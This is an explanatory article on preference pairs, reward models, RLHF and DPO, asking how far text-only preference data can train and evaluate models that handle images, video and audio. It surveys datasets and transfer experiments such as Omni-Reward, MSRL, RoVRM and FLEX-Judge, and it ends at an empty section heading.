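# Why text-only preference datasets fall short for training and evaluating all-modality models

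## Preference data and all-modality models

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer an annotator preferred. Developers use these datasets to adjust a model after its initial training and to check whether an automatic judge agrees with people. Researchers first applied the technique of training on human comparisons to simulated robots and Atari games, but it became standard through language models, and the available data reflects that history. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo et al., 2026) describes text comparisons as abundant and labelled multimodal comparisons, which involve images or video as well as text, as scarce. Developers of models that also handle images and speech therefore have a practical reason to ask how useful text comparisons are for their models.

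A single entry in a preference dataset is a preference pair. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a prompt, modelled on real use, for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. Suppose answer A tells the whole story, answer B stops while the two animals are still on the sand, and an annotator picks A. The pair consists of the prompt, both stories and the label "A". The label does not record the annotator's reason, which might have been the missing ending, the length or the style.

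Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and gathered comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked several answers at once, which saves effort because a ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model is a model that learns from preference pairs to score answers as people would. Developers usually start from a trained language model, remove the layer that outputs words and install a small one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects these scores to people's choices:

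P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If story A scores 2 and story B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will choose A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training uses the same formula, but the choices are known and the scores have to fit them. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Reducing the average penalty over many thousands of pairs raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers, most strongly for pairs that the reward model currently ranks incorrectly.

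The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. Scores from different prompts therefore share no common scale, and a 2 for a bear story and a 1 for a drawing of a bear do not mean that the story is better.

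### Two ways to train on preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues describe, contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the annotators' comparisons. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because without the penalty the model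 may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It starts from a known result about the RLHF objective. For any reward r, the best possible model takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for r gives

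r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability under the new model, π_ref the probability under the starting model and Z(x) the rescaling constant. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a penalty that needs only the pairs and the two models:

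loss = −log σ( β log [π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] )

Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of story A and halved that of story B. The difference inside the brackets is log 4, and σ(log 4) is 0.8, so the model now implies an 80% chance that an annotator prefers A. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, more strongly where the implied ranking is wrong. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

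### Why the methods moved to other modalities unchanged

Neither formula specifies a modality (text, images, audio or video), so the answer y can be a story, a photograph or a recording of birdsong. Bradley–Terry needs a network that can score the answer, and DPO needs a model that can assign it a probability. A model that builds images from discrete tokens, the units in which language models also handle text, can assign a probability to an image much as it does to a sentence.

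Researchers have extended text preference methods to other modalities. Rafailov and colleagues named training generators in other modalities as a possible use of DPO. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for image questions with the standard recipe, replacing the output layer of a model that reads images and keeping the text loss unchanged. Wang and colleagues give the same loss for tasks with images and video. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call PPO and DPO "modality-agnostic" and say that, intuitively, preference pairs should be enough for every modality, though they go on to argue for adding written critiques.

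The loss can be computed on any pair of answers, but that does not ensure that a reward model trained on pairs of stories learns anything about photographs. RLHF includes a drift penalty because reward models become unreliable on answers unlike those they were trained on, and photographs are very different from stories.

### Reward models that score and reward models that write

The reward models described so far are discriminative, which means they read a prompt and an answer and output a score. A generative reward model writes its judgement instead. It typically reads the prompt with both answers and names the better one, often after some reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to train it. Developers can train it to predict the annotator's choice by next-word prediction. They can also use reinforcement learning with an automatic check, which gives one point if the verdict matches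 the annotator's label and another if the output has the required format. Both methods use human preference pairs as the source of correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared generative and discriminative reward models, all trained on the same data, on two benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of labelled pairs, and the score is how often a model picks the right answer. On Multimodal RewardBench, a generative model that reasoned at length scored 82.2%, against 64.5% for a plain discriminative one, with its widest leads in safety and coding. On VL-RewardBench, the discriminative model did better, with 75.6% against 71.4%. The choice therefore depends on the task and the computing budget. A written judgement lets a developer see which details the model identified, but it takes far more computation, and an RLHF run needs a great many judgements. Zhang and colleagues chose the discriminative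 type for that reason, while Wang and colleagues report that the field as a whole has been moving to the generative type. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built one of each.

### What an all-modality model is

An all-modality model accepts input and produces output in text, images, audio and video. Researchers also call such models any-to-any or omni-modal. The definition is hard to meet, mostly because of the output requirement, and many well-known systems do not meet it.

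A common alternative is a language model that calls separate models to produce other media. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists text and images as input and only text as output, with no support for audio or video. Users can still get images through it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the language model decides when to call a separate image model and rewrites the user's request. When a user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, for example, the language model adds an instruction that both animals look cute and friendly. xAI offers the same arrangement with its own image model. According to Reka's *Rho-1* (2026), most AI systems are pipelines of this sort, in which each specialist model sees a narrow request instead of the full conversation. Reka has an interest in making this claim because it sells an alternative, but the OpenAI and xAI documentation fits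 the description. Reka's own model handles text, images and video in one network, but not audio.

In a pipeline, the language model produces only text, including the prompt it writes for the image model, so text comparisons can in principle cover all of its output. The image model needs comparisons of images. If a user dislikes the otter, the developer can't tell from a label on the picture whether the rewritten prompt or the image model caused the problem. In an all-modality model, one network does both jobs, and the developer needs preference data for everything the network can produce.

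Some developers use a middle design, attaching image or audio generators directly to a trained language model. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes this design for separating generation from understanding. Baidu instead trained ERNIE 5.0 from scratch to understand and generate text, images, video and audio, which makes it an all-modality model in the full sense.

Such models are still unusual. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates recent models with published architectures. Of the fifteen listed as both understanding and generating across modalities, none handles all four modalities in both directions, because none combines audio with video. The table does not include ERNIE 5.0. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (NAVER Cloud, 2026) describes a model with text, audio and vision as both input and output, which its makers call any-to-any.

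The word "Omni" in a product name doesn't reliably indicate which modalities a model can produce. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model that accepts all four modalities, but An and colleagues list text as its only output. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) also lists all four as inputs, with video with sound as the output. In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google promised image and audio output later. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists text and video output for the successor, and no audio support on that platform.

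### Task codes

Models differ widely in their inputs and outputs, so researchers label tasks with short codes such as T2I, with the input before the 2 and the output after it. T stands for text, I for image, V for video and A for audio. Ji and colleagues collected preferences for eight such tasks. Jin and colleagues cover nine; they leave out mixed text-and-image answers and add image editing and 3D objects. Together the two lists contain ten codes.

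| Code | The model receives | The annotator compares |
|---|---|---|
| T2T | A written request | Two texts |
| TI2T | A question and an image | Two texts |
| TV2T | A question and a video | Two texts |
| TA2T | A question and an audio clip | Two texts |
| T2I | A description | Two images |
| T2V | A description | Two videos |
| T2A | A description | Two audio clips |
| TI2I | An image and an editing instruction | Two edited images |
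| TI2TI | Text and an image | Two answers that mix text and images |
| T23D | A description | Two 3D objects |

TI2T, TV2T and TA2T are understanding tasks, in which the model takes in an image, a video or a sound and responds in text. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model is given a picture of a kayaker and has to identify what the person is wearing. In generation tasks, the model produces an image, a video or a sound, as when a user asks for a picture of a cat. TI2TI involves both understanding and generation, since the model has to interpret one picture and produce another. T23D is a generation task, although Jin and colleagues turned each object into flat views so that models that take images as input could evaluate it.

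In an understanding task, the annotator compares two texts, as with the bear stories. A reward model trained only on text can process both, but it cannot check either against the picture. In a generation task, the answers are pictures or sounds, which the same reward model cannot process until someone describes them in words.

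## What text-only preference data leaves out

Suppose a user asks a model how to tie a bowline, a knot that forms a fixed loop at the end of a rope, and a preference dataset holds two written answers. Answer A gives every step: make a small loop, bring the end up through it, pass the end behind the standing part (the long, load-bearing part of the rope) and tuck it back down through the small loop. Answer B doesn't say to pass the end behind the standing part, so the knot falls apart. The annotator picks A.

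A reward model can learn from many pairs like this one that complete, correct steps are better than incomplete ones. But the pair contains no information about other things that can matter to the user of an all-modality model: what an attached photo or recording contains, how a generated picture or clip looks and sounds, whether the parts of a mixed answer fit together, and whether text was the right form for the answer.

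### Evidence outside the text

Suppose the user attaches a photo of the rope. One answer reads "Make a small loop near the end," and the other reads "Take the end behind the standing part and back down through the loop." The user needs the first instruction if the photo shows a straight rope, and the second if the end already sticks up through a small loop. The prompt and both answers are worded the same in either case, but the correct preference label is reversed.

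A text-only reward model scores only the wording, so the difference between the scores is the same for both photos, and the model ranks one case correctly and the other incorrectly. More text pairs can't fix this, because the cases differ only in the photo. A caption can help if it mentions where the end of the rope is, but "a rope on a wooden table" would not. Wang and colleagues use caption-based data in one training stage and then use the images and videos themselves.

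Some questions depend on several pieces of evidence. Ji and colleagues built 164 test questions that each combine text, a picture or video, and sound. In one of them, the picture shows a frightened person and the recording contains a barking dog, and a model needs both to explain the fear.

### Qualities that text does not have

If a user asks for a video of someone tying a knot, the rope may pass through itself, a hand may gain a finger between frames, or the narration may hiss. Written answers never have these faults, so a reward model can't learn to penalize them from labels on written answers.

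Speech is closer to text, since a spoken answer can use the same words. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) generated answers to 80 prompts with GPT-4 and had annotators either read them or hear them in a synthetic voice. Three annotators rated each spoken answer, on scales from 0 to 2. Average ratings were lower for audio than for text, falling from 1.70 to 1.44 for length, from 1.72 to 1.59 for amount of information, and from 1.84 to 1.77 for ease of understanding. Most of the low ratings for length and information went to answers that were too long or too dense. An eight-step list for tying a bowline may work well on a page, where the reader can look back at step three, but badly when read aloud.

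Ratings for relevance, helpfulness and correctness did not differ significantly between the two media. This favors reusing text preferences for these qualities, but all the ratings were at least 1.95 out of 2, which left little room for a difference.

### Consistency between the parts of an answer

A model might answer the bowline question with written steps and a drawing. Suppose the end goes around to the left in the steps but to the right in the drawing, which shows a mirror-image bowline. Both are correct, since a mirror-image bowline holds just as well, but a beginner who follows them together will get stuck. An annotator who judged the text and the drawing separately would approve both.

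*VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's preferences about video with sound can't be split into separate judgements of the picture and the sound. The paper compares human choices on 1,150 pairs of clips with seven automatic metrics for qualities such as picture quality, sound quality and synchronization. The metrics picked the same clip as the annotators 50% to 57% of the time, and the best way of combining them reached 58.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

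These numbers alone don't establish the argument, because the metrics may be poor. Some of them compare the sound with the picture directly, and they did little better than the others. Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes in picture and sound together, provides a more useful comparison. It agreed with the annotators on 57.8% of pairs when it reasoned in writing first, and the judge that Huang and colleagues trained from it reached 68.4%. The improvement therefore came from training on joint comparisons, not from access to both streams. That training also included reasoning written by Google's Gemini, so the human labels may not explain all of the improvement.

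### The choice of modality

Someone at a desk who asks how to tie a bowline may want a diagram. Someone holding a rope in both hands may want spoken steps, and a beginner may want a short video. When both answers in a preference pair are text, the label can't record that the annotator would have preferred a video to either.

Most multimodal datasets have the same limitation. A text-to-image preference pair compares two images, so it can't record that a sentence would have been more useful. Adding a separate dataset for every task would still leave the choice of modality unlabelled. Ji and colleagues instead asked 25 annotators to vote on which combination of modalities suited each instruction.

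Pipelines in which a language model calls an image model are a partial exception, because a text-only preference pair could compare a response that makes the call with one that doesn't. But the annotator would still have to see the resulting image to judge whether the call was worthwhile.

### What open datasets cover

Image generation has the largest sets of human comparisons, and they are bigger than some well-known text datasets. *UrbanAlign* (2026) lists HH-RLHF, a standard text dataset, at 170,000 pairs. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPDv2, which has 798,000 comparisons of images. Its successor, HPDv3, has 1.17 million (Ma, Shui and colleagues, *HPSv3*, 2025). *FestDPO* (2026) lists 851,293 pairs for Pick-a-Pic v2, which collected choices from users of an image-generation website. Image generation is therefore an exception to the general description of multimodal comparisons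 as scarce.

HPDv2's comparison counts overstate the number of separate human decisions. In the training set, one annotator ranked the images in each of 107,515 groups of four, and each ranking gives six comparisons, for a total of 645,090. In the test set, ten annotators judged every group, so the 153,000 comparisons cover only 15,300 different pairs of images. Image datasets also go out of date as generators improve. Ma and colleagues criticize HPDv2 for stopping at Stable Diffusion 2.0, and they added images from newer generators and high-quality real photographs.

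Data for image understanding is fairly plentiful but narrow. Ji and colleagues found in 2024 that most of it aimed to make models more helpful and to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things the image does not show. Preference pairs that target hallucination address the problem of missing evidence, because annotators must check the answers against the image. They give less guidance on open-ended questions, where several answers may be accurate but one is more useful. To address this, *OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides 200,000 training samples with varied images, complex questions and several answer formats.

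There was little preference data for video generation in 2024, but several larger datasets appeared in 2026. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) describes 60,000 pairs of videos of people, made with 24 generators. *FIRM-Video* (2026) provides about 90,000 annotations on 29,348 videos, but these score individual videos rather than compare them. Huang and colleagues contributed 10,300 human comparisons of video with sound. Preference data for video understanding remains scarce. For the multimodal stage of their training, Wang and colleagues assembled 20,038 examples from open datasets, of which 2,343 concerned video understanding and none audio.

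Audio has the least data. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) screened roughly 500 papers and found that only 6% used preference signals directly. For audio understanding, *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) took pairs from two public sets of audio descriptions and kept only those on which all four annotators agreed, about 1,500 from each set. For music generation, *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) collected 4,027 human comparisons and added a larger set labeled by an AI. Cho and colleagues built SpeechPref, a set of 20,000 pairs of spoken answers judged by annotators who could only listen. However, the answers are texts read by a synthetic voice, so the dataset trains a model to write text that suits listening and contains little about how a voice should sound.

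| Task | Dataset | Year | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | HH-RLHF | 2022 | 170,000 pairs | *UrbanAlign* |
| T2I | ImageReward | 2023 | 137,000 pairs | Ma and colleagues |
| T2I | HPDv2 | 2023 | 798,000 comparisons | *Human Preference Score v2* |
| T2I | Pick-a-Pic v2 | 2023 | 851,293 pairs | *FestDPO* |
| T2I | MHP | 2024 | 918,000 pairs | Ma and colleagues |
| T2I | HPDv3 | 2025 | 1.17 million comparisons | Ma and colleagues |
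| TI2T | RLAIF-V | 2024 | 83,124 pairs | Jin and colleagues |
| T2V | Human-centric videos | 2026 | 60,000 pairs | *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* |
| Text to video with sound | VAPref-10K | 2026 | 10,300 comparisons | Huang and colleagues |
| TA2T | AudioCapsEval and ClothoEval, unanimous pairs | 2025 | 3,028 pairs | *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* |
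| T2A (music) | CMI-Pref | 2026 | 4,027 comparisons | *CMI-RewardBench* |
| Spoken text answers | SpeechPref | 2024 | 20,000 pairs | Cho and colleagues |
| Eight tasks | align-anything-200k | 2024 | 200,000 annotated examples | Ji and colleagues |

The last dataset in the table is the broadest. It includes audio as both input and output, as well as answers that mix text and images. Its coverage of mixed answers is limited because one model, Chameleon-7B, produced all of them. A reward model trained on these pairs is exposed to only that model's characteristic mistakes.

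### Omni-RewardData

Even developers who try to cover every modality have had to use the data available. Jin and colleagues trained their omni-modal reward model on Omni-RewardData, a dataset they assembled with 317,000 pairs covering four tasks.

| Task | Pairs | Share | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI2T | 161,302 | 51% | RLAIF-V (83,124), OmniAlign-V-DPO (50,000) |
| T2T | 74,277 | 23% | Skywork-Reward-Preference (50,000) |
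| T2I | 70,008 | 22% | a sample of HPDv2 (50,000) |
| T2V | 11,795 | 4% | VideoDPO (10,000) |

The dataset contains no audio pairs, for either understanding or generation. It also has no pairs for video understanding, image editing or 3D objects, all of which appear in the benchmark that Jin and colleagues built alongside it. About 248,000 of the pairs come from existing datasets, so the mixture largely reproduces the field's uneven coverage of modalities. Jin and colleagues made the other 69,000 by adding free-form criteria, written in plain language for each comparison, to existing text and image pairs. These criteria varied the standards of judgement but didn't extend the data to other modalities.

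### Do different prompts mean different preferences?

Ji and colleagues argue more generally that data from one modality can't substitute for data from another. Their argument uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes for texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They plotted the embeddings of the prompts in align-anything-200k, found that prompts for different tasks occupy different regions, and concluded that training an all-modality model "cannot rely solely on data from specific modalities".

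The plot shows only the text of the prompts, with no answers or labels, so it can't show whether people want different things from a video than from a paragraph. Ji and colleagues took the prompts from 24 datasets, with different sources for each task. Text prompts came from collections such as UltraFeedback, and audio prompts came from collections of sound descriptions such as AudioCaps. They then used AI models to rewrite the prompts to suit each modality, stressing change over time for video and sound quality for audio. Prompts with such different origins and wording would separate on the plot even if people judged every answer by the same standards.

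Distance between prompt embeddings is a poor guide to whether users' preferences differ. "Explain how to tie a bowline" and "Close-up video of hands slowly tying a bowline on a dock" would probably be far apart, yet a user would want the correct steps in both cases. The first prompt also has the same embedding whether the user reads the answer or hears it, but Cho and colleagues found that people rate the length of an answer differently in those two situations. The plot does support the weaker claim that developers should test a text-trained reward model on unfamiliar prompts, such as the video request, before relying on it.

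*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) directly tested whether people's preferences change when the content stays the same but the modality changes. The study used 100 prompts, each with two answers. One group of participants read the answers and another heard them in a synthetic voice, with about nine ratings per answer in each group. The two groups gave the same answer the higher average rating for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

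This is much stronger evidence that modality affects preference than the embedding plot is, but it doesn't show that readers and listeners have unrelated preferences. Averages of nine ratings are noisy, so chance can decide the winner when two answers are about equally good, and two groups of readers would also have disagreed on some prompts. Agreement between the groups rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only the prompts with a clear winner in both groups. It was also higher, at about 65%, for the 60 prompts that made sense without the previous turn of the conversation. All participants were in the United States, and the audio used text written for reading, so the result may not hold for natural speech.

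Missing preference data matters in practice only if a reward model can't learn the same preferences from another source. Jin and colleagues' reward model became better at judging audio without training on any audio pairs. The effect of relying on text-only data therefore depends partly on how much of what a model learns from written answers, such as a preference for complete and correct steps, carries over to images, video and sound.

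## How far preferences learned from text carry over

Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether text preferences help with other modalities. They trained separate copies of MiniCPM-o-2.6, a model that accepts text, images, video and audio, on different parts of Omni-RewardData. They then checked how often each copy picked the same answer as the annotators on the nine tasks of their benchmark, Omni-RewardBench.

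### One model, different training pairs

All the copies kept the original encoders, which convert pictures and sounds into numbers that the language model can process. Training changed only the language model and a small output layer that produces the score. So if text pairs improved a copy's judgement of audio, the improvement came from how the language model used the sound.

The table gives accuracy in percent on comparisons that have a clear winner. Guessing gives 50%.

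| Task | Original model | Text pairs (74,277) | Image-question pairs (161,302) | Image and video generation pairs (81,803) | All pairs (317,382) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 74.0 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 59.8 | 85.8 |
| TI2T | 66.1 | 67.2 | 73.7 | 55.4 | 72.8 |
| TV2T | 71.6 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 59.7 | 79.5 |
| TA2T | 69.8 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| T2I | 58.5 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| T2V | 61.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 72.8 |
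| T2A | 54.8 | 58.1 | 63.6 | 58.8 | 66.4 |
| T23D | 54.9 | 56.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| TI2I | 48.8 | 59.9 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| Average | 62.2 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 73.7 |

Training on text pairs raised accuracy on text, video understanding and audio understanding, and made little difference on image questions. It lowered accuracy on image generation to 51.5% and on video generation to 49.8%, which is no better than guessing. Conversely, training on pairs of generated images and videos cut accuracy on text from 74.0% to 59.8%.

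The image-question pairs help explain this. Their prompts include pictures but their answers are text, and they had much the same effect as the text pairs. They improved judgement of text by as much and left image generation at 47.6%. Adding pictures to the prompts therefore did not teach the model to compare pictures. The kind of answer in the pair mattered more than the kind of input. Existing reward models show a similar split. Across the models that Jin and colleagues tested, scores on text, image and video understanding rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9, as do scores on image, video and 3D generation, mostly at 0.7 to 0.8.

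Two tasks don't fit this division. Text pairs raised the image editing score from 48.8% to 59.9%, and image-question pairs improved audio generation more than pairs of generated images and videos did. The reason is unclear. The large gain on 3D objects from image and video pairs is less surprising, since the model received each object as a set of 2D views.

The copy trained on all the data averaged 73.7% and did best on both audio tasks, although the data contains no audio pairs. Preferences can therefore carry over to a modality that is absent from the training data.

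### What else could explain the results

The full mixture's higher average probably comes from the variety of its data, not the quantity, even though it is more than four times as large as the text set. Picking the best of the three copies trained on smaller sets for each task would give an average of 73.3%, almost the same as for the full mixture, so combining the data mainly gave one model the separate strengths of the three. Quantity doesn't explain the losses either. The text set and the generation set are nearly the same size, and the copy trained on the image-question set did no better on image generation than the copy trained on text, despite having twice as much data.

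The original model acted as a generative reward model, whereas the trained copies were discriminative, so any difference between the first column of the table and the others mixes the effect of the training data with the effect of this switch. Comparisons among the trained copies avoid this problem and show the same pattern. On image generation, the text-trained copy scored 51.5%, against 67.8% for the copy trained on images and videos. On audio understanding, the text-trained copy scored higher, with 74.6% against 63.5%.

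Jin and colleagues also ran a version of the test that includes ties, in which text pairs appear to improve video generation slightly, from 39.7% to 43.9%. That version favors the trained copies, because they set each copy's tie threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy, while the original model had to call ties on its own.

The benchmark's use of free-form criteria also limits the result. Every test comparison comes with a written standard, such as whether a description of a sound covers all its characteristics. GPT-4o wrote criteria for about a third of the text training pairs as well. When Jin and colleagues removed all 69,000 pairs of this kind from the full mixture, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 62.3% on text and from 75.5% to 59.3% on audio understanding, even though 50,000 ordinary text pairs remained. Accuracy on image generation did not fall. A good part of what carried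 over from text to audio may therefore be the skill of applying a written instruction to an answer, rather than general knowledge of what people like. A developer who has only ordinary text pairs should expect a smaller benefit.

Each task has between 229 and 529 comparisons, and fewer when ties are excluded, so chance could account for part of the five-point gains on video and audio understanding. It is unlikely to explain the eleven-point changes on text and video generation.

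### The case for starting with text

Wang and colleagues make the strongest case for text preferences. Their method, multi-stage reinforcement learning (MSRL), is based on the idea that a model can learn from text alone how to reason about which answer is better, and then needs only a little multimodal data to apply that reasoning to other modalities. They trained generative reward models from InternVL3.5, a family of open models that accept images.

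In the text stage, the model first imitates 40,000 written judgements to learn the required format, then undergoes reinforcement learning on 400,000 text pairs. The parts of the model that process images do not change during this stage.

According to Wang and colleagues, two obstacles prevent the model from simply applying what it has learned from text. The "task gap" is a difference in what the model has to decide. With a text pair about tying a bowline, it decides which explanation is better. With an image question, it decides which answer fits the rope in the photo, and with image generation, which of two pictures matches a description. The "modality gap" is a difference in the form of the input. Even when the decision is the same, a model may judge a rope well from a sentence about it and badly from a photo.

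To close the task gap, Wang and colleagues took about 19,400 multimodal comparisons and replaced every image and video with a description written by GPT-5. They trained the model on the new tasks using these captions, so its input was still only text. They gave it a small extra reward for naming the type of task before judging, and repeated one example from the text stage for every five new ones to reduce the risk of it forgetting its earlier training.

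To close the modality gap, they used distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another model or of an earlier version of itself. The steps are as follows:

1. The caption-trained model writes several judgements of the same comparison, working from the caption.
2. A filter finds the majority verdict and discards every judgement that disagrees with it or breaks the format.
3. The filter keeps the remaining judgement in which the model had the highest confidence.
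4. The model receives the actual image or video and learns to produce the caption and the selected judgement.

In the final stage, the model trains on 20,038 comparisons with the original images and videos. Of these, 8,000 are image questions and about 9,700 are pairs of generated images or videos.

On VL-RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version of MSRL scored 75.9%, against 66.6% for a generative reward model trained on the same multimodal data without the earlier stages. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.5% on video understanding and from 70.2% to 75.7% on image generation. On two video generation benchmarks, it rose from 68.3% to 81.4% and from 78.2% to 80.1%. Large amounts of text training therefore don't have to ruin a model's judgement of pictures, although the results from Jin and colleagues might suggest that they do. The results probably differ because MSRL's training ends with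 thousands of picture and video pairs.

Wang and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and measured the effect on VL-RewardBench.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.9 |
| Without reinforcement learning on captions | 74.3 |
| Without distillation | 73.4 |
| Without the final multimodal stage | 72.6 |
| Without the text stage | 68.8 |
| Baseline trained on multimodal pairs only | 66.6 |

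The text stage contributes the most, about seven points. Some of that may come from practice with the format, because removing the text stage also removed its 40,000 written judgements. The stage contributes almost 13 points on general instructions, but only about five on hallucination and four on reasoning.

Every comparison in VL-RewardBench is between two text answers to a question about an image. Text pairs were already useful for understanding tasks in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. The ablations therefore don't show how much the text stage helps with judging generated images or videos, for which the full method had about 9,700 relevant training pairs.

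### Why MSRL is not text-only

The model that scored 72.6% without the final stage benefited from images in three ways, so its score doesn't show that text alone is nearly sufficient. GPT-5 processed each picture to describe it. The labels in the caption stage came from multimodal datasets, so they record which answer was better given the picture. Distillation then used the pictures themselves.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's descriptions and tried several mixtures of caption and text data for the caption stage. The best mixture scored 75.5% on this version, about the same as the finished model scored on the original images. A judge that receives only words can therefore evaluate answers about pictures well if a strong model has described the pictures first. This supports the claim that the reasoning carries over, but a developer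 who does without image preferences still needs a good source of visual information.

Caption quality is especially critical for judging hallucination, because the judge can check only the details in the caption. Captioning is also less practical for conveying the qualities of a generated video, such as an unnatural movement that lasts a fraction of a second.

### Reward models with no image preferences

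The MSRL ablations don't include a model that stopped after the text stage, but those in *RoVRM*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, do. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a discriminative reward model on text pairs, then on pairs with captions and finally on pairs with images. They used it for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers (eight in most of these tests) and the reward model selects one.

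Text training greatly reduced the need for image data. Training on 5,000 image pairs after the text stage gave results comparable to training on 83,000 image pairs without it. With no image pairs, the text reward model was still usable but gave worse results, particularly in reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n sampling, a reward model can only choose among answers the original model has written, whereas reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers that score higher. If a text-trained reward model gives a high score to a fluent description of an object that isn't in the picture, reinforcement learning teaches the model to write more such descriptions. A text-only reward model may therefore be good enough to choose between finished answers but still be a poor guide for training.

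Adding more text sometimes made results worse. Wang and colleagues selected text pairs for RoVRM by estimating how each would change the reward model, and kept those whose effect was closest to that of the data in the next training stage. Selecting 20,000 text pairs worked better than selecting 40,000. After reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on all the available data, the model hallucinated in 32.2% of its answers on the AMBER benchmark, compared with 23.4% when the data was selected and 29.1% when the reward model was trained on image pairs alone. On this measure, adding unselected text and caption data was worse than adding none.

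Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, transferred preferences without any further training. They started with two models that developers had built from the same language model, Llama 3.1. One could process images, and the other was a text reward model. Because the two share a parent, their internal weights correspond, and it is possible to add up the changes that each underwent:

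merged = parent + λ(vision model − parent) + λ(reward model − parent)

Here λ controls how strongly the changes count. The merged model keeps the vision model's image encoder and the reward model's scoring layer.

On VL-RewardBench, the vision model scored 42.9% and the text reward model 38.9%, both worse than guessing. The simplest merger, a weighted average, scored 51.0%, and the best scored 59.7%. Without the images, the best merger fell to 44.5%, so the improvement depended on visual information. This is good evidence that preferences learned from text can combine with a separately learned ability to process images. But 59.7% is a modest score, and the best merger still scored at chance on general instructions. Li and colleagues also used 400 image preference examples to choose the merger's settings, so the method still relied on some multimodal labels.

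In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) used only about 1,000 written judgements of text answers, each with an explanation, to train judge models that accept images. A language model had produced the judgements, and the team kept only those whose ratings matched GPT-4o's. On a benchmark of 14 kinds of image task, one of the trained judges agreed with people on 65.5% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. LLaVA-Critic, which was trained on 113,000 examples with images, reached 68.9%. The model that the team started from scored 42.5%. A score below 50% suggests that it often failed to choose either answer, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give a verdict at all.

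Ko and colleagues also report that their judges beat GPT-4o and Gemini on some tests of generated images, edited images and generated videos. This appears to contradict Jin and colleagues' finding that training on text pairs makes a model worse at judging generated images and videos. The amount of training may explain the difference. When Ko and colleagues increased the number of text examples, their judge got better at text and worse at images, including generated ones. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites an existing ability. A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model how to weigh two answers without damaging its visual abilities. Jin and colleagues used 74,000 pairs and trained the model to output a score without reasoning, which probably changed it much more.

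### Text pairs compared with image pairs

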